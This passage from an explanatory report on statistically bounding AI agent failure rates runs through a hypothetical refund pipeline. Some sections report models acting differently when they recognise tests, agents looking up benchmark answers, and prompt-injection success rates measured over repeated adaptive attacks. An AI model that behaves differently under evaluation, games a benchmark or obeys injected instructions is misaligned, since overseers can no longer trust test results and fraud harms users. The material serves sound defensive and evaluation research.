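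Agents are cheaper to test than aircraft. If a run of the invented pipeline costs 10 cents, the 3 million clean runs needed for a bound of 1 in a million would cost $300,000, which a large company could afford. But someone also has to check that each payment was right. At one minute per payment, that would take a clerk about 25 working years, so developers are likely to use another model to check the payments, and its mistakes would affect the bound.

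### Driverless cars as a test case

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating such a rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the journal version of *Driving to Safety* cites neither of the 1993 papers, which had made the same kind of argument for aerospace.

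In September, Waymo (2026) reported that its driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, which is within 2% of RAND's figure. It also reported that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out to about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

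There is still too little evidence to show that Waymo's death rate is below RAND's benchmark. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and publishes no separate figure, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, the zero-failure formula would give a bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark. If all three were fatal, the bound would be 2.9. The comparison is also rough, since the benchmark counts deaths on every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's figures are for crashes on city streets.

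Kalra and Paddock predicted this pattern. They calculated that a few million miles could be enough to establish injury and crash rates, but that test-driving could not establish a low death rate before the public started using the cars. Most of Waymo's miles come from carrying the public, so the company had to decide the cars were safe enough before it had the evidence from those miles.

Waymo pools miles from many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each release. The 271.3 million miles therefore come from a series of different systems, and the newest may be better or worse than the average. The refund shop would have the same problem if it pooled test runs from different versions of its system.

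The size of the driverless cars' advantage also varies a great deal with what counts as a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, whereas until 2025 driverless-car companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for crashes with any injury, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%.

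### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference, the method behind Popov's estimates for cars, can include that knowledge in its starting distribution, called the prior. But if a test produces few or no failures, the result depends mostly on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that an assessor who specifies a complete prior without good grounds risks drawing dangerously unsound conclusions.

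Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the partial beliefs that an assessor can justify, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the typical inputs as a level of confidence θ that the failure rate is below some value ε, and a lower limit on the rate.

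Suppose the shop wants to show that its failure rate is at most p, and before testing it is θ sure that the rate is at most ε, a stricter target. After n clean runs, the worst-case prior has just two points. It puts the favourable probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate allowed there and so the one that a clean test supports least. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. The shop's confidence in the claim is then at least

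θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The lower limit on the rate drops out of this formula and matters only when some runs fail.

Let p be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000. The number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on the prior belief:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
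| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary formula requires 2,995 runs. With a strong prior belief, the shop needs almost three quarters fewer, but with a 50% prior belief it needs more than 2,995. The same calculation for driverless cars reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 76 million, given 90% prior confidence that the cars cause at most a tenth as many deaths as human drivers.

The prior belief has to set a stricter bound than the claim (ε < p). If ε equals p, the formula returns θ however many clean runs the shop adds, because the worst-case prior then puts all the probability so close to p that no test could show whether the claim is true.

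The reduction in testing is therefore only as justified as the prior belief behind it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists work that bases such beliefs on evidence from earlier, similar systems or from the same system before an update, which would help a company in Waymo's position. It also describes staged deployment, in which developers first gain enough confidence to run a small fleet for a short period, then use its safe record to justify a longer one. For language-model agents, 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 before any testing would be hard to defend, because earlier systems have rarely shown such a rate and a new model can differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody has listed.

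### Dividing the input space into cells

Another way to make better use of tests is to find out where the failures are. In 2022, Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, presented a model for classifiers, systems that sort inputs into categories. The group, based mainly at the University of Liverpool, estimates the probability that the next input gets the wrong label in four steps:

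1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that everything inside a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's weight, the probability that a real input falls into it, from a sample of operational data.
3. Estimate each cell's local error by trying random inputs from it and counting wrong labels.
4. Multiply each local error by its weight and add up the results.

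The sum is the operational profile formula from earlier, applied to tiny cells. Each cell's weight and error are both uncertain, and the model includes both uncertainties in the total. If a cell has a weight of 10%, give or take 2 percentage points, and an error of 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, it contributes 0.1% to the total, give or take about 0.04 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes. They estimate that points of different classes are at least 0.004013 apart, and divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. The weighted error is 0.4891%, with an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. A plain average over cells gives only 0.30%, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

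The narrow margin is hard to believe. On ordinary test data, the same classifier got 1.8% of points wrong, nearly four times the supposed upper bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the classifier resists small changes to its inputs, but the way they label cells that contain no data probably contributes too. They run the classifier on random points in each of these cells and take the majority answer as correct, so if the classifier is wrong throughout a cell, the method records no error. The published formula also gives the stated bound only if the figure the paper lists as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound would be about 0.88%, still below the test error.

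For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the group compresses the images, estimates the weights in the compressed space, and tests a random sample of cells. Text raises a more basic problem because the method requires neighbouring inputs to share a correct answer, and "I received the parcel" and "I never received the parcel" differ by one word but call for opposite decisions. The refund shop could still use cells based on business categories, such as requests for damaged clothing under $50, but it would have to show that the requests within each cell are alike.

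### Dependent runs and unrepresentative requests

All the bounds above assume, among other things, that test runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe dependence with one additional number, the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. Failures then come in clusters with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). Since there are fewer clusters than failures, a test is more likely to miss them all, and the rule of three becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − λ)). If half of all failures are followed by another, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Failures could cluster this way in the refund pipeline if a carrier's outage causes several wrong decisions in a row.

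Repeating the same requests loses more information. Suppose the shop collects 600 requests and runs each five times. If the pipeline always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the 3,000 runs provide no more information than 600 would, and the bound is 0.5%. Repeats help measure how much the pipeline varies on one request, but new requests provide more information about the overall failure rate.

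The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that collected data often don't, because developers prefer balanced sets with enough examples of every category. If 10% of the shop's 3,000 test emails have attachments, only 300 of the clean runs involve such emails, and those runs alone support a bound of about 1%. If attachments then rise to 40% of real requests, as in the earlier example, the shop can get a combined bound with 95% confidence by bounding each group at 97.5% confidence and weighting the bounds by the new mix. The result is 0.57%, more than five times the original bound.

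### Judges that miss failures

A bound on wrong payments is really a bound on wrong payments that the judge noticed. Suppose the shop uses a language model as a judge and it misses 10% of failures at random. If the pipeline fails with probability p, the judge flags a failure with probability 0.9p. A test without any flags then bounds 0.9p, and the shop has to divide the result by 0.9:

U = 0.0998% / 0.9 = 0.111%

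To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,330 runs instead of 3,000. That is a small increase, but calculating it requires knowing that the judge misses 10% of wrong payments. If the shop plants 50 known wrong payments in the test and the judge catches 45, the true miss rate could still be as high as 20%, which raises the bound from 3,000 runs to 0.125%. Since each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

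Misses by the judge would be much worse if they were not random. A judge built on the same model as the deciding agent may misread the refund policy in the same way. It would then miss every failure caused by that misreading, however many runs the shop did. Planted failures would reveal the problem only if someone had thought to include one of that kind. The shop needs people to check some of the payments that the judge approved, preferably without seeing its verdict.

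False alarms are easier to deal with, since a clerk can review every flag. If nobody reviews them, they make a system look worse than it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that include refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so the team kept only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly for all agents. A benchmark with that many errors cannot support a bound of 0.1%, because its errors may have caused most of the recorded failures.

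### Models that recognise a test

The shop can draw conclusions about real use from clean test runs only if the agents behave the same way in both, but language models can often distinguish tests from real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

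Recognizing a test matters because it can change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. Models took covert actions less often when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and experiments that changed this awareness indicated that it was a cause of the drop.

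Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, documents a more ordinary version from 2026. The tests used GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. Some of the file paths given to the agents contained the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team removed the name from the paths and blocked the common copies. If an agent looks up the answers, its success rate is not evidence of how it would perform on tasks whose answers aren't online.

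Suppose the refund agents recognise half of the test requests and take enough care with those that they never fail on them. Only 1,500 of the 3,000 clean runs then count, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the judge also misses 10% of failures, the bound rises to 0.22%. This correction is of limited use because the shop can't reliably measure how many tests the agents recognise, and asking them gives a rough idea at best.

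The shop can reduce the difference between testing and real use by replaying real past requests, with their original formatting, against a copy of the payment system. It can also have clerks check a random sample of live payments. The same formulas apply to this sample, and because the payments are real, there are no signs of a test for the agents to recognise. A failure in the sample would cost real money, but the proved cap keeps each loss below $200.

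### How agents vary when they repeat a task

Most published results for agents come from one run per task, which cannot show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were the 26 verified ones from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA. The team also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose, and it scored the agents on twelve metrics in four groups:

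| Group | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, and similar cost across runs | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models handled faults and formats well; rewording still hurt many |
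| Predictability | Calibration (confidence matches the success rate), discrimination (more confidence in tasks that succeed), and a score combining both | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of violations | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

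The team computes outcome consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is an agent's success rate on one task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On Princeton University's dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that fails almost everything still counts as consistent, and one that copes with broken tools scores close to the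 maximum for that, so even the weakest agent gets 0.69. Reliability trails accuracy by less than the raw ranges suggest. The highest accuracy covers 76% of the distance from the lowest accuracy to a perfect score, and the highest reliability covers 58% of the same distance on its own scale.

On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is discouraging for a shop that wants its agents to pass doubtful cases to a clerk. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

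The study can compare agents, but it is far too small to certify one for payments. Five runs without a failure on a single task give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate for that task. Even an agent that passed all 130 runs on τ-bench would have an upper bound of 2.3% if the runs were independent, and about 11% if repeats of a task always ended the same way.

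## Rare failures and repeated attacks

A failure that is rare in one run can become likely over many. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Similarly, if a hypothetical refund pipeline pays wrongly in 1 of 1,000 runs and handles 1,000 requests a day, it has a 63% chance of making at least one wrong payment on any given day. Even if it paid wrongly in only 1 of a million runs, the chance of at least one wrong payment over a year would be 31%.

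The formula can overstate the chance of failure when someone repeats the same request. Suppose the pipeline's failure rate, averaged over requests, is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, sending one of them 100 times produces at least one failure with probability 63%. But if 1 request in 100 always fails and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen request leaves the chance at 1%, because every attempt has the same result as the first. Choosing a new request at random each time would again give 63%. In general, if the failure rate q varies from case to case and each case gets k attempts, the chance of a failure is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all cases. This is never higher than the chance the simple formula gives for the average rate.

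Measured curves often lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers got past the model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A simple mixture, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%, fits much better, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

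The mixture also implies that further attempts would achieve nothing, but the data are not enough to confirm this. If each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding on the resistant cases, the success rate after 100 attempts would be only two percentage points higher, but 1,000 attempts would succeed in 78% of cases. Extending such a curve far beyond the last measured attempt is therefore risky.

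Attackers who learn from each refusal are more likely to succeed on their tenth attempt than on their first, so the simple formula may give too low a figure. Once they find a prompt that works, they can keep using it.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The zero-failure bound counts every clean run alike, although some of those runs may have come close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

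1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many outputs and count. If the behaviour is a specific text, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of it, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads the values between 0 and 1 over an unlimited scale.
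3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score that only one query in n should exceed, and so the elicitation probability of the worst query to expect among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line amounts to

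−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−β)

where c and β are constants that follow from a and b. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the refund shop finds that 1 request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong payment, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast continues that pattern:

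| One request in | has at least this chance of a wrong payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The shop would receive 100,000 requests in 100 days, so by then it should expect one request with a risk of about 1 in 60, far higher than any in the test.

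Jones and colleagues also use the same tail to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each is sampled once. The aggregate risk equals 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), the many-attempts formula with a different probability pᵢ for each query. They found that it could be high even when no single query was dangerous.

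In their main experiments, they tried to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models of 2024. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, fitted the tail to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with what happened on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

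| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Those misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes the system seem safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

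The team also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment, sampling full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. In another experiment, the team varied the instructions that set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst setup was to make it choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error across all such questions, including ones on self-preservation, was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no setup in the test has made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

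These forecasts come without a confidence level, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test, so the forecasts are not failure bounds. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and the deployment queries came from the same source as the test queries. The method does not work if the worst failures come from a different population than ordinary requests. If 1 request in 50,000 is of a kind that always causes a wrong payment, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one, and the ten worst ordinary requests give no evidence that such requests exist.

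The refund shop also couldn't calculate the chance of a wrong payment from the probability of a single text, because the payment results from several calls to a model. It would have to run each request many times to estimate that chance, and even 500 runs would be too few to measure a chance of one in a million.

### Importance sampling

If testers have some idea where the failures are, they can test those cases more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let O(x) be the probability that request x arrives in real use, as before, and T(x) the probability that the testers choose it. The estimate from n runs is

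p̂ = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · O(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio O/T reduces the weight of requests that the testers chose more often than they occur.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 includes a handwritten receipt, and the invented pipeline pays wrongly on 2% of these and never on anything else. Its true failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so an ordinary test of 3,000 requests would probably find no failures. If half of the test requests have handwritten receipts, the shop should see about 30 failures in those 1,500 runs. Each failure is weighted by the share of real requests with handwritten receipts divided by their share of the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 30 × 0.002 / 3,000, or 2 in 100,000. An ordinary test would need 1.5 million runs to find as many failures.

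The correction works only if the test includes every kind of request that can fail, and it becomes unstable if some kinds rarely appear in it. In this example, a failure on an ordinary request would have 999 times the weight of a failure on a handwritten receipt, so a single one would raise the estimate from 0.002% to about 0.07%. If failures on ordinary requests do occur but the test happens to miss them, the estimate will be much too low yet look precise.

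In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a small language model give the highest probability to a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token, so they are likely to fail when such inputs are hard to find.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need an example of the failure. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each activation into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, enough to reveal much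 rarer events. In their tests, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

Recombining is valid only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If a strong push towards the token always comes with a remainder that cancels it, the method will count combinations that the model never produces. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, identifies this as a source of bias. Both papers concern single tokens and a precisely specified source of inputs, which is a much simpler problem than estimating how often an agent pays the wrong customer.

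### Why an average does not bound an attacker

All these methods estimate the average failure probability over ordinary requests, Σ O(x) · q(x), but an attacker who can find the request most likely to fail succeeds with probability equal to the largest q(x). A strange wording with a one-in-a-billion chance of coming from an ordinary customer adds at most one in a billion to the average, even if it causes a failure every time.

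A claim about attacks therefore has to state what the attacker can do. For the refund pipeline, it might read: "A customer who can write any email and attach any image, but cannot see the agents' reasoning, has at most a 5% chance of obtaining a wrong payment within ten attempts." These limits matter because an attacker who can see the reasoning learns more from every refusal, and one with a copy of the pipeline can practise without the shop noticing.

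Attempts on different victims also count towards the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which reaches every agent that summarises one of them. If each agent has a small independent chance of obeying the email, the attacker is likely to succeed with at least one.

### Attack success by number of attempts

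Those emails would be prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while working. A fraudster could hide such instructions in a receipt sent to the refund pipeline. Some developers publish the success rates of these attacks in system cards, which are documents about a model's tests.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives results by number of attack attempts on a benchmark run by Gray Swan. The attacks came from public competitions in which people tried to subvert agents. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across models and used them in 37 scenarios involving code, other tools and on-screen computer use.

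| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If attempts had been independent, the attack success rate after 15 attempts would have been about 5.8% for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5. The measured rates were lower, so these curves also flatten. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with filters that pass some requests to an older model, and the other models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

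Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing, so a rate measured in one environment may not hold in another. For Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, but in 0.3% when it wrote code. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while in on-screen work the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

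All 1,804 attacks in the benchmark existed before the test. Anthropic warns that such fixed sets can create a false sense of security. It also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes, an added safeguard, inspect what an agent's tools return and flag suspicious content.

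| Model, with extended reasoning | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%; 31 of 40 | 56.9%; 38 of 40 | 12.8%; 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%; 27 of 40 | 90.9%; 40 of 40 | 18.2%; 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 | 19.5%; 36 of 40 | 15.8%; 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a better attacker can reverse a ranking as well as raise the rates. A defence that looks strong per attempt may also do little against someone who can keep trying. The probes cut the attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 36 scenarios,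 compared with 38 without them.

The older attacker's results also show how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attempt had a 9.3% chance of success in every scenario, 200 independent attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but the attacker failed in nine.

These tests are harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as a forecast. They are less reassuring for a shop whose pipeline handles refunds, because a fraudster can learn how it responds by making small claims from several accounts.

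The figures describe a whole system, which may include more than the named model. In the test with the stronger attacker, filters sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters did not choose requests at random, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests sent to Opus 4.8.

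With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood ten attack attempts in each of 110 browser environments. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that attackers would succeed within ten attempts in at most 2.7% of similar environments. But this bound applies only to attacks like the ones used, which the testers had developed against an older model.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how badly such a bound can fail outside those limits. Anthropic commissioned a firm to test an automatic safety check in its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the firm's result covers only the attacks it tried.

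Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. OpenAI publishes less detail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported that score in October for instructions hidden in outside content, and 99.99% for direct attempts to override the model's instructions. If the remaining 2.87% were the success rate of independent attempts, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 25% of the time, but a single score is not enough to tell whether those assumptions hold.

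VentureBeat warned in mid-2026 against comparing OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's, because OpenAI tested known attacks while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted. It found no figure in the cards from Google and Meta. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored too close to the maximum on common tests for the tests to be informative, and that it had trained an automated attacker to find more weaknesses.

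### Randomised smoothing

A stronger attacker can make any measured success rate out of date. Randomised smoothing avoids this by covering every change to an input up to a certain size, including changes nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose the refund shop has a classifier that labels photographs of parcels "damaged" or "undamaged". To certify its answer for one photograph, the shop would do the following:

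1. Make a few noisy copies by adding random amounts to every pixel value, and take the classifier's most common answer as the candidate. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, here 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Make 1,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Say 990 are for "damaged".
3. Calculate a lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label. The Clopper–Pearson method gives 98.3% with 95% confidence.
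4. Convert this share into a certified radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(share), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here it is 0.25 × 2.12, or 0.53.

No change smaller than R can alter the majority answer. Changing the photograph shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, but after a small change the old and new distributions overlap so much that "damaged" must keep more than half of the votes. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and has unlimited attempts. The 95% applies only to the estimate of the vote share. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the classifier's answer on a single copy, so the shop must run the classifier a thousand times per photograph.

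The radius measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If a change of 0.53 is spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel value changes by about a third of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a similar radius, 0.5, for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The certificate does not show that the answer is right, and it does not protect against a customer who sends a photograph of somebody else's broken parcel.

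### Why small changes are a poor measure for language

People usually would not notice a change to an image that is small in this sense. Text has no such measure, because adding one word can reverse the correct decision, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A prompt injection may add several paragraphs, and it does not have to look like the original text, because the agent's user may never read it.

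Research since 2025 has made certificates for text faster and their assumptions more explicit, but the guarantees remain narrow. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. In a test on sorting news articles by topic, its method certified correct answers for about 39% of texts against one such edit and 14% against two. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, far simpler than the models that run agents.

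SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always stops working once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that such an attack rarely works, and uses known attacks to estimate how often it still does. This is more realistic, but the guarantee again depends on attacks that someone has already tried, and it may not hold for an injection in plain English, which can survive many spelling changes.

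### Removing the capability

The shop can also make some failures impossible by removing the ability they require. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 notes that any agent that can both read private data and act for a user is exposed to prompt injection. An agent that reads hostile text but has no tools cannot send money, even if the text takes full control of it.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on this principle in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a stated policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. This is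 a moderate reduction, and the guarantee holds regardless of the number of attempts, but it covers only what the policy forbids.

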